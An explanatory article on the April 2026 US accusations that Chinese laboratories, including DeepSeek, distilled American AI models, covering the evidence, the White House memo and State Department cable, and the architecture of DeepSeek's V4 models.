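# DeepSeek V4 and the White House distillation accusations of April 2026

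## Distillation and the charges made against DeepSeek before April 2026

On April 23, 2026, the White House accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. The alleged method was distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A day later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released previews of two large language models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and officials and commentators connected the two events. American officials and companies had been accusing DeepSeek of distillation since January 2025, when its earlier model R1 shook the stock market.

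DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It publishes open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own machines. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model writes. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. Models read and write text in units called tokens, often a word or part of one. "Frontier model" is a loose term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Helen Toner, who heads a security and technology centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, gave Gemini 3, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.7 and Grok 4 as examples in April 2026 (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the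 U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

### How distillation works

A developer who wants a weak model to get better at arithmetic word problems can ask a stronger model, the teacher, how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 2:40 and arrives at 4:15. The teacher replies that 2:40 to 3:40 is 60 minutes and 3:40 to 4:15 is another 35, so the journey takes 95 minutes. The developer collects many thousands of such question-and-reply pairs and fine-tunes the weak model, the student, on them. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples.

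During that training, the student receives the question and the beginning of the teacher's reply, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher produced more probable, by lowering the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the reply, where *p* is the student's probability for the teacher's token. If the student gives "95" a probability of 0.2, that token adds about 1.6 to the sum, compared with about 0.2 at a probability of 0.8. With enough pairs, the student starts to work in small steps as the teacher did, including on questions that nobody put to the teacher. The written-out working is the valuable part because "95" alone gives the student little information about how to reach the answer.

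Google researchers described a stricter form in 2015, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole spread of probabilities and not only the token it settled on. Customers of a commercial API generally cannot do this. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, writing in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, points out that these services do not expose the necessary information, and prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data. (The limit matters for V4, because on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it, needs those probabilities at every token.)

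A teacher can also help without supplying any text for the student to imitate. The think tank CNAS's paper *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using one model to clean another's training data, or to grade its answers during reinforcement learning, when a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever scored well. Such uses make distillation hard to define. In *The distillation panic*, published by Interconnects, Lambert imagines a developer who uses a GPT model to make training data for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, and then trains a third model on that text. It is unclear whether the third model counts as distilled from GPT.

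Toner explained to the senators that distillation can only speed up or replace some phases of building another model. It does not give the developer a copy of the teacher model, as stealing the weights would.

### When a case becomes contested

Most distillation is routine. Large models are expensive to run, so laboratories train smaller, faster versions on their outputs. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. According to CNAS, OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers who want custom versions of its models. Researchers outside the big companies also use distillation. Lambert describes Nvidia's Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models.

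Distillation becomes contentious when the teacher model belongs to a competitor that restricts how customers may use it. The terms of use for Claude and GPT generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing language models, though Lambert says the companies have mostly not enforced this clause. Not all American firms have respected it. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he first said that AI companies generally distil one another and then, when pressed, answered "Partly."

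A breach of terms is a contract matter and is hard to treat as theft under American law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that AI companies do not own a copyright in their models' replies, and that replies available to any account holder make poor trade secrets. Nor does an ordinary breach of terms generally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. But using false identities or trying to get back in after a provider has cut off access might support a civil or even a criminal case. The legal case therefore depends mostly on how the model was accessed. The US government's phrase "adversarial distillation" reflects this, since it refers to distilling a company's model covertly, at scale and against its terms.

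### R1 and the first charges

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. R1 appeared to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million, a small fraction of what American laboratories were spending (Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*). Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On January 27, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost more than a sixth of its market value as investors questioned whether good models needed so many chips.

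Distillation offered another explanation for the low cost. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. Reports differ on what OpenAI and Microsoft did at that point. FDD's policy brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) says the companies claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, while a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) says they opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation. Just Security adds that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's API.

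OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, but the step-by-step answers they did see might have been enough to train a rival. Nolan (2025) observed in *Fortune* that without access to DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI could struggle to show what DeepSeek had done. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes four stages of training: fine-tuning on thousands of "cold-start" examples of conversational reasoning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a larger mixture of data, and more reinforcement learning. The two fine-tuning stages could have used another model's answers. In the reinforcement learning stages, the model learns from its own attempts, so an outside model could at most have graded them.

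The House Select Committee on China concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have used unlawful distillation to create R1. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute repeated that finding before the same committee a year later, and added that V3, the model underneath R1, often introduces itself as ChatGPT (Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Distillation could explain this behaviour, but so could training on web pages, because by 2024 the public web held a great deal of text written by ChatGPT, and a model can pick up the name from it without its makers ever querying OpenAI. Lambert does take similar slips in newer Chinese models, which call themselves Claude, as a sign of distilled fine-tuning data (natolambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

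### OpenAI's letter of February 12, 2026

A year after R1, OpenAI sent the committee a letter titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quoted OpenAI as saying it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" finding ways around its access restrictions and disguising where their requests came from. They also quoted OpenAI as saying it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, for distillation.

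OpenAI based this claim on activity on its own platform and an internal review. In their coverage of the letter, neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported how many accounts or queries were involved, or how OpenAI had tied the accounts to DeepSeek's staff. OpenAI was more guarded about other Chinese developers and some university laboratories. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI inferred distillation in those cases from patterns of use that would be "highly beneficial" to someone building a competing model. OpenAI also made a political argument, telling the lawmakers that China should not be able to advance "autocratic AI" by repackaging American work (Michigan Public (2026)). DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

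### Anthropic's figures of February 23, 2026

Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, it alleged that they had breached its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

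People often attach the 16 million to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic's own breakdown is very different.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Part of the total | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | under 1% | reasoning on varied tasks; grading of answers; politically safe rewordings of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | multi-step work with tools; coding and data analysis; computer use; vision |
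| MiniMax | over 13 million | nearly four fifths | coding by AI agents; use and coordination of tools |

Anthropic did not divide the 24,000 accounts among the companies, so nobody outside can say how many were DeepSeek's.

Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in each attribution, citing network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. In DeepSeek's case, it described coordinated traffic across accounts, which it traced to "specific researchers at the lab". Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, the kind of text the train example above would need. Anthropic had more evidence against MiniMax. It caught that operation while it was still running, matched its timing to MiniMax's public product plans, and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a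 new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. It reported no comparable evidence connecting DeepSeek's exchanges to a particular DeepSeek model.

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but it released only a description of the evidence. The post includes no logs or researchers' names, and its one sample prompt is an approximation. It also gives no dates for DeepSeek's activity, so it is unclear whether the exchanges came early enough to be useful for V4. Lambert noted that Anthropic had not confirmed which of its products the laboratories used. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the charges. Anthropic also has a stake in the charges, as a competitor and a long-standing supporter of limits on chip exports to China, and the post argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits.

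The day after the post, Lambert argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were "only scratching the surface", were probably the work of a small team, and would have a negligible effect on the then unreleased V4. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, had about 20 billion.

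CNAS reaches a more alarming result, but it overstates DeepSeek's share by treating the three companies as one group. It says that even divided among them, the extracted tokens would exceed R1's entire fine-tuning set, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". By Lambert's method, DeepSeek's share is between a quarter and three fifths of that set. That is still too much to dismiss if the text was good and went into fine-tuning, and Lambert's "negligible" is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic could also count only what it detected on its own service, so DeepSeek may have used Claude in ways Anthropic missed. OpenAI's letter concerns a separate set of accounts of unknown size.

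Toner told the Senate on April 22, the day before the White House acted, that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models, but that public information did not show how much this helped them. Measuring the effect directly would mean training the same model twice, once with the American models' outputs and once without them. CNAS concedes that outside analysts have neither DeepSeek's starting model nor its training data, and that the runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

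## The White House memo of April 23 and the State Department cable that followed

On April 23, 2026, the day after Toner's testimony, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". OSTP lists it as NSTM-4, the fourth in a series of National Science and Technology Memoranda. In the memo, Kratsios made an accusation and described what the administration would do next. The memo took effect at once, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), but it imposed no penalties.

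### The charge

Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The Indian news agency ANI quoted the passage at length in *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* (2026). According to Kratsios, the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which conceal who is sending the requests, and jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around the limits a model's maker has set. He said the purpose was to expose proprietary information and systematically extract the models' capabilities.

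Some news coverage went further than the memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) referred to "China-backed actors", and Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) blamed China itself. Kratsios's sentence states where the organisations are based but does not accuse the Chinese government of directing or paying for them. The Examiner also described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, while the memo describes people opening accounts and sending prompts.

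Kratsios made a stronger claim on X than in the signed memo. In a post that MeriTalk quoted, he wrote that the United States "has evidence" of campaigns "to steal American AI". The memo's phrase, "information indicating", is more careful and could cover intelligence reports, tips from the companies, or both.

The memo names no company, as Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) pointed out. It also identifies no model built this way and presents no evidence for the charge. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which strongly supports government action, acknowledged after the memo came out that the debate had so far rested on the targeted companies' disclosures. The charge's only figure, "tens of thousands" of accounts, is consistent with the roughly 24,000 that Anthropic reported in February. Kratsios may have had separate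 intelligence pointing to the same scale, or he may have been repeating Anthropic.

The memo is therefore weak evidence about how DeepSeek built V4. It shows that officials with access to classified material were willing to endorse the companies' general complaint, but it provides no way to connect that complaint to any one laboratory.

On Friday afternoon, Beijing time, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the White House accusation. Guo called it groundless and one of several "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to the ministry's own English text, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026). Other translations of his answer sound harsher. He speaks of a "slanderous smear" in AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026)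 and tells Washington to stop "technological coercion" in Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington also rejected the White House's "baseless allegations" and said Beijing took the protection of intellectual property seriously, according to an early version of the Reuters report by Satter (2026). Guo's denial was as general as the accusation and did not mention DeepSeek, proxy accounts or training data.

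### Legitimate and adversarial distillation

Kratsios accepted distillation as a normal way to make smaller models and a legitimate part of the AI ecosystem. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from a Washington think tank that wants the government to go further, reads the memo as also protecting developers of open-weight models and companies that sell distillation to their own customers. Kratsios objected to distillation that is "surreptitious", "unauthorized" and on an industrial scale. Because these criteria concern secrecy, permission and volume, the same training procedure can be acceptable in one case and objectionable in another.

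Chinese critics say Washington applies the test selectively. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points to Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley made with text from OpenAI's GPT models, and to Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, but did not say so when promoting it, and admitted it only after outside developers found Kimi's name in the software's responses.

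Cursor's case is embarrassing but a weak parallel, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use and Cursor didn't need disguised accounts to get them. Alpaca and Vicuna are closer parallels because their makers trained on a competitor's outputs, but these were university projects whose methods were public. The Fudan article's complaint about the memo's language is stronger. Kratsios described the campaigns as copying American industry's innovations, although distillation does not transfer the teacher model itself.

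Volume is the hardest part of the test to apply to DeepSeek, because Anthropic attributed only a small share of the exchanges to it. Whether that share alone would be an "industrial-scale" campaign is a matter of opinion.

### The claims about performance and safeguards

Kratsios conceded that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He argued that they nevertheless let foreign companies offer cheap products that seem to match the American ones "on select benchmarks". (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions on which developers compare models.)

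Distillation could plausibly produce the kind of model the memo describes. A student model trained on a teacher's answers to coding and mathematics problems improves most in those subjects, which many well-known benchmarks test, and may fall well short of the teacher on tasks the answers did not cover. But developers who never touch a rival's model also tune their products to the popular tests, and a company can cut its costs through better engineering, so a cheap model with good scores fits the memo's description whether or not its makers distilled anything. That matters for V4, which came out the next day with low prices and high scores and seemed to many readers to be exactly what Kratsios had described. Toner had warned the senators against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft. She said that several other factors mattered at least as much as distillation, including real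 innovation by Chinese engineers and illegitimate routes such as hacking and insiders.

In the memo, as quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that the campaigns "allow those actors to deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models and to undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". He was describing what distillers could do, and he cited no model in which anyone had done it.

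Distillation can lose safeguards even if nobody deliberately removes them. A student model learns only from the replies its developer collects. If these are mostly useful answers to technical questions, they include few examples of the teacher model refusing a dangerous request, so the student learns little about when to refuse. Filters that an American company runs on its own servers, separately from the model, do not pass to the student at all. The student's developer has to add its own protections, and some developers do this more thoroughly than others. On neutrality, the closest public support was Anthropic's allegation in February that DeepSeek had asked Claude for politically safe rewordings of sensitive questions. If accurate, the allegation shows that DeepSeek used an American model to help with censorship, but not how the answers affected a finished product.

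In a closing warning that Axios quoted, Kratsios wrote that as detection improves, foreign entities that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models. This makes sense for future models, because a developer that loses access to its teacher model has to find new training data elsewhere. But better detection at OpenAI or Anthropic would not make an existing model, such as a downloaded copy of V4, any worse.

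### The four commitments

Kratsios listed four things that the administration would do:

1. Share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale unauthorised distillation, including the tactics and the actors involved.
2. Enable the companies to coordinate better against such campaigns.
3. Develop best practices with industry for identifying the campaigns, limiting them and repairing the damage.
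4. "Explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

He presented these as following from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment.

The first commitment suggests that the government had names, or expected to get them, and meant to give them to the companies rather than to the public. The second responds to the risk that competitors will break antitrust law if they share information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. But Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that the companies were sharing little because they were unsure what the existing guidance permitted. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed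 a similar worry about cybersecurity with a joint statement that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing. The Law Reform Institute, the Just Security author's own organisation, has asked the two agencies for guidance on distillation as well. Until they give it, company lawyers have good reason to be cautious, despite the White House's stated aim of enabling companies to share information.

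The fourth commitment drew the most criticism. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2026) compared the whole package to the ineffective measures Washington had tried during twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren thought the steps were reasonable and would make some difference, but that Chinese laboratories had too much to gain to stop. An article in Just Security was more sympathetic to the vagueness. It argued that a government that has not yet decided on a punishment can offer to withhold it if the other side changes its behaviour, an option that an automatic penalty would remove. This works only if the other side believes punishment is likely, and the article acknowledged that the record of American responses to Chinese theft gives cause for doubt.

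Uren and IAPS both noticed that Kratsios left out computer chips. Uren considers American limits on chip exports to China Washington's strongest tool, and a company needs chips to train on distilled text as it does for any other training. IAPS also wanted the administration to deal with Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres abroad, and to say which legal powers it would use against offenders.

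### The State Department's cable

A day after the memo, the State Department took the accusation to other governments and named the accused. *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek* (Satter, 2026) describes a diplomatic cable, seen by Reuters and dated Friday, April 24, that the department sent to American diplomatic and consular posts around the world.

The department told its diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with their foreign counterparts. It said the aims were to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". It mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. The department had sent a separate message for American diplomats to raise in Beijing as a demarche,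 a formal representation from one government to another.

Foreign governments were a sensible audience because DeepSeek is widely used outside China. According to Satter, its models remain among the most used on international platforms that host open models, even though many Western and some Asian governments have banned their officials from using DeepSeek over data privacy. A warning about a model's origins gives those governments a second reason to avoid it.

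The cable added little to the evidence. Its passage on performance repeats Kratsios's wording with the two halves reversed, and its passage on safeguards also follows the memo closely. Reuters paraphrased the start of the safeguards sentence, so it is unclear whether the State Department kept the word "allow" or accused the companies outright of stripping protections. The company names were new for a government document that week, but Reuters reported no account records, dates or technical findings to support them. The names match Anthropic's list, which suggests that the department relied at least partly on Anthropic's disclosures.

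Nothing that Reuters quoted or paraphrased from the cable mentions V4. Satter mentioned the launch separately, as background. Reuters did not print the whole cable, so V4 could appear in the rest, but there is no public sign that it does. Readers could easily have thought the cable was about V4 because the same news story covered both the cable and the launch.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer Reuters. DeepSeek has previously said that it trained V3 on naturally occurring data from the web and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI. That statement does not rule out ChatGPT text picked up from the web unintentionally, and it does not cover V4 or Claude. The Chinese embassy responded on Friday, after the early version of the story had gone out, with a statement that repeated Guo's words from that afternoon almost exactly.

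### Who could have reacted to whom

Washington is twelve hours behind Beijing in April, so the dates alone are misleading. The Washington Examiner had published a story about the memo by 11:33 a.m. on Thursday, close to midnight in Beijing. Liu (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 Release*, puts DeepSeek's announcement at around noon on Friday, Chinese time. A Qatari newspaper published AFP's account of Guo's reply at 11:30 a.m. in Doha, or 4:30 a.m. in Washington.

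| Washington time | Beijing time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, April 22 | Wednesday to Thursday | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves a bill on model theft, 43 to 0. The Senate Judiciary Committee holds its hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. |
| Thursday, April 23, by 11:33 a.m. | Thursday, by 11:33 p.m. | Kratsios's memo is public. |
| Thursday, some hours before midnight | Friday, some hours before noon | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5. |
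| About midnight, Thursday to Friday | Friday, April 24, about noon | DeepSeek releases the V4 preview. |
| Friday, April 24, by 4:30 a.m. | Friday, by 4:30 p.m. | Guo rejects the White House's accusation. |
| Friday, hour unknown | Friday or early Saturday | The State Department issues its cable, and Reuters reports it the same day. |
| May 13 to 15 | May 13 to 15 | President Trump plans to visit Beijing, with a summit with President Xi Jinping on May 14. |

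The memo became public about twelve hours before V4's release, so it cannot have been a response to it. Kratsios could have known that V4 was close, since the industry had been waiting for it, but there is no evidence that he chose the day for that reason. A simpler explanation is that Congress had taken up distillation the day before, in a committee vote and a Senate hearing, and the companies had been pressing the issue since February.

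DeepSeek announced V4 half a day after the first reports of the memo, and most of that time was night in China. That was too little time to prepare two large models with documentation and support for Huawei's chips, but a company with a finished release could have decided overnight to publish it at noon. The Fudan article describes the launch as "strategic timing" but gives no evidence of such a decision beyond the dates. The release of GPT-5.5 could equally well have prompted the launch, or DeepSeek could have fixed the date weeks in advance.

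The State Department, by contrast, probably did know about V4 when it sent the cable. DeepSeek announced the model very early on Friday, Washington time, so a cable sent during office hours that day would have followed the launch. The cable still looks more like a planned second step than a reaction to the launch, because the department had borrowed much of the text from the memo and had arranged a separate message to Beijing, though the launch could have led it to send the cable sooner.

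The summit with Xi may have influenced what American officials said in public. The two countries had eased tensions with a truce the previous October, and Defense One expected chip exports and intellectual property theft to come up in Beijing. Uren suggested that Kratsios left out chip controls because a quarrel over them could upset the meeting. The same motive could also explain why he named no companies. If so, the restraint applied only to public statements. Within a day, the State Department had named three Chinese companies in a cable to its diplomats and sent Beijing a formal message. Both became known because Reuters saw the cable.

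## What DeepSeek released on April 24 and how the million-token context works

On April 24, DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 with two models, the larger V4-Pro and the faster V4-Flash. It offered both through its chatbot and API and published their weights. It also made a one-million-token context window the default in all its official services. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, and a million tokens is roughly 700,000 English words, longer than *War and Peace*.

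Million-token context windows already existed. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), includes test results at that length for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's claimed advance was a much lower cost.

| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 43 |
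| Training text | 33 trillion tokens | 32 trillion tokens |
| Download size | 865 GB | 160 GB |

The download sizes come from the programmer Simon Willison, who tried both models on launch day. V4-Pro was probably the largest open-weight model published by then, larger than Moonshot AI's 1.1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 and more than twice the size of DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2 (Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*). DeepSeek used the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change or sell the software. Unlike the terms for Claude and GPT, it doesn't prohibit using outputs to build a competitor. Other companies can host the model, and Nvidia does. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* (2026) gives the release date as April 23, probably because it was still Thursday evening in California.

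DeepSeek says the training text includes web pages, mathematics, code, scientific papers and other long documents, and records of AI agents at work, but it doesn't list the sources. It says it filtered out mass-produced machine-written web pages, which can degrade a model trained on them. Such a filter would also catch some stray ChatGPT text, though DeepSeek doesn't say how much it removed.

By Lambert's method, the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleged in February come to at most about one part in 9,000 of V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens. Mixed in with the rest of the training data, DeepSeek's text from Claude would hardly have mattered. If it made a difference, it did so in post-training, the later and much smaller stage that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant.

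### Mixture of experts

V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters for each token because it has a mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek carried over from its earlier models.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. In a mixture of experts, the developer splits the feed-forward part into many small networks, the experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the best few. Every layer of V4-Pro has 384 such experts. The router picks six, and one further expert handles every token. (In the first three layers a fixed rule based on the token's identity does the picking.)

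Based on the dimensions DeepSeek published, each expert has about 66 million parameters. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, they account for about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token uses seven experts per layer, or about 28 billion parameters across all layers. Most of the remaining 21 billion active parameters are in the attention components.

The design saves computation but not storage, because the server has to keep every expert ready in case the next token needs it. DeepSeek reduces the storage by keeping most experts' parameters at four bits each, which lets V4-Pro fit into 865 GB. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, it would take more than three terabytes.

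### Why long contexts are expensive

Mixture of experts doesn't solve the problem that long texts pose for attention. Suppose a user pastes in a long set of legal files, with the sentence "The deed is in the blue cabinet" on page 40. Hundreds of thousands of tokens later, the user asks where the deed is. To answer, the model has to get that information from page 40 to the token it is writing.

Each layer does this by computing three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query *q* by the key *k* of each earlier token, and a large product marks that earlier token as relevant. The layer turns the products into weights that add up to one, giving earlier token *j* the weight exp(*q·k*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*q·k*ᵢ) over all earlier tokens. Then it multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If the tokens about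 the cabinet receive most of the weight, their content dominates the sum. Each layer of V4-Pro runs 128 of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own query.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text continues, so the model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. This avoids a great deal of repeated work, but as the text grows, the cache still takes up more memory and each new token still requires more computation.

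One difficulty with long contexts is computation. In ordinary attention, the model compares every new token with every token before it, so a text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons for each attention head in each layer. That is half a million comparisons for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million.

The other is memory. DeepSeek's baseline is a common attention design that stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, at two bytes per number, so a token takes up 4,096 bytes per layer. In a model with 61 layers, a million tokens would fill about 250 GB, and the server would need that much for each user with a conversation that long.

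DeepSeek V3.2 had already addressed the first problem by having each new token attend to only a selection of the earlier ones. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (Liu and Li, 2026) explains that V4 also reduces the number of entries in the cache by merging neighbouring tokens, whereas older compression methods shrink each entry but keep roughly one per token.

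### How V4 shortens the list

Most of V4's layers alternate between two kinds of attention. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges a few tokens at a time and then reads selectively. For each new token, a CSA layer in V4-Pro works as follows:

1. It merges every four earlier tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. Each number is a weighted average, and the model learns during training how to set the weights. The groups overlap, since an entry also draws on the four tokens before its own, which softens the boundaries between groups. The same entry serves as both key and value.
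2. It scores all the entries with a small, cheap component called the lightning indexer. The indexer has 64 short queries of its own, multiplies each with a shortened key for the entry, sets negative products to zero and adds up the rest with learned weights.
3. It keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. (V4-Flash keeps 512.)
4. It runs ordinary attention over those entries.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry. The list is short enough that an HCA layer skips the scoring and attends to every entry.

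Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek says it includes this window because recent tokens usually matter most for the next one, and because a token can use only completed groups, so without the window it would have no access to its nearest neighbours.

In the deed example, a CSA layer can recover the words "blue cabinet" from page 40 if the indexer ranks the right entry among the top 1,024. An HCA layer always includes page 40, but only as part of an average over 128 tokens, which may preserve the subject of the passage but lose the cabinet's colour.

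With 1,000,000 tokens already in the context, V4-Pro does the following for each new token:

| | CSA layer | HCA layer | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens merged into one entry | 4 | 128 | 1 |
| Entries for the whole text | 250,000 | 7,812 | 1,000,000 |
| Entries scored beforehand | 250,000 | none | none |
| Entries read | 1,024 | 7,812 | 1,000,000 |
| Recent tokens read uncompressed | 128 | 128 | already included |
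| Total read | 1,152 | 7,940 | 1,000,000 |

(A million doesn't divide evenly by 128. The 64 tokens left over at the end fall inside the window.)

The 1,024 chosen entries stand for about 4,100 tokens, or 0.4% of the text, but a CSA layer's indexer still has to score all 250,000 entries for every new token. With the sizes that DeepSeek published, the scoring takes about two billion multiplications per layer, while reading the chosen entries and the window takes only about 150 million. DeepSeek runs the scoring at four-bit precision, however, so each of those multiplications takes less computation. An HCA layer needs about one billion multiplications. A layer of the same dimensions that read all million tokens would need about 131 billion.

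V4's attention still requires more computation as the text gets longer, because doubling the length doubles the number of entries to score. But the computation grows far more slowly than in ordinary attention.

DeepSeek began training the models on sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in steps to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. V4-Flash used ordinary dense attention for its first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro used it for longer. DeepSeek introduced the selective reading at the 64,000-token step, after briefly training the indexer.

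### The savings and their price

DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, while V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. It also estimates that V4's cache is about 2% of the 250 GB that the common design needs, or about 5 GB for V4-Pro. Part of that reduction comes from storing most of the cached numbers in one byte each instead of two.

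These are DeepSeek's own estimates, but the cache size can be checked against the published settings. A CSA entry takes 576 bytes in DeepSeek's mixed format, plus a small key for the indexer, and covers four tokens. An HCA entry of the same size covers 128 tokens. Over 61 layers, the cache takes close to 5,000 bytes per token, or 5 GB per million tokens, which agrees with DeepSeek's 2% estimate.

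The percentages apply only at a million tokens. On a short question, attention is a small part of the computation, and V4-Pro probably needs more computation per token than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active parameters, up from 37 billion. The new attention mainly benefits programs that load an entire code base and AI agents that accumulate long records of their own actions.

Compression also loses information. In DeepSeek's tests of finding specific passages in a long text, performance is stable up to about 128,000 tokens and then declines visibly, although DeepSeek still considers it strong at a million. The model is therefore likely to miss more when the window is full than it would in a shorter text.

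To limit risk, DeepSeek kept many components it had already tested, which it concedes made the architecture "relatively complex". Training was also unstable, and the training error sometimes jumped suddenly. DeepSeek found two remedies that worked, without fully understanding why. One computes the router's choices with slightly older parameters, and the other caps extreme values inside the experts.

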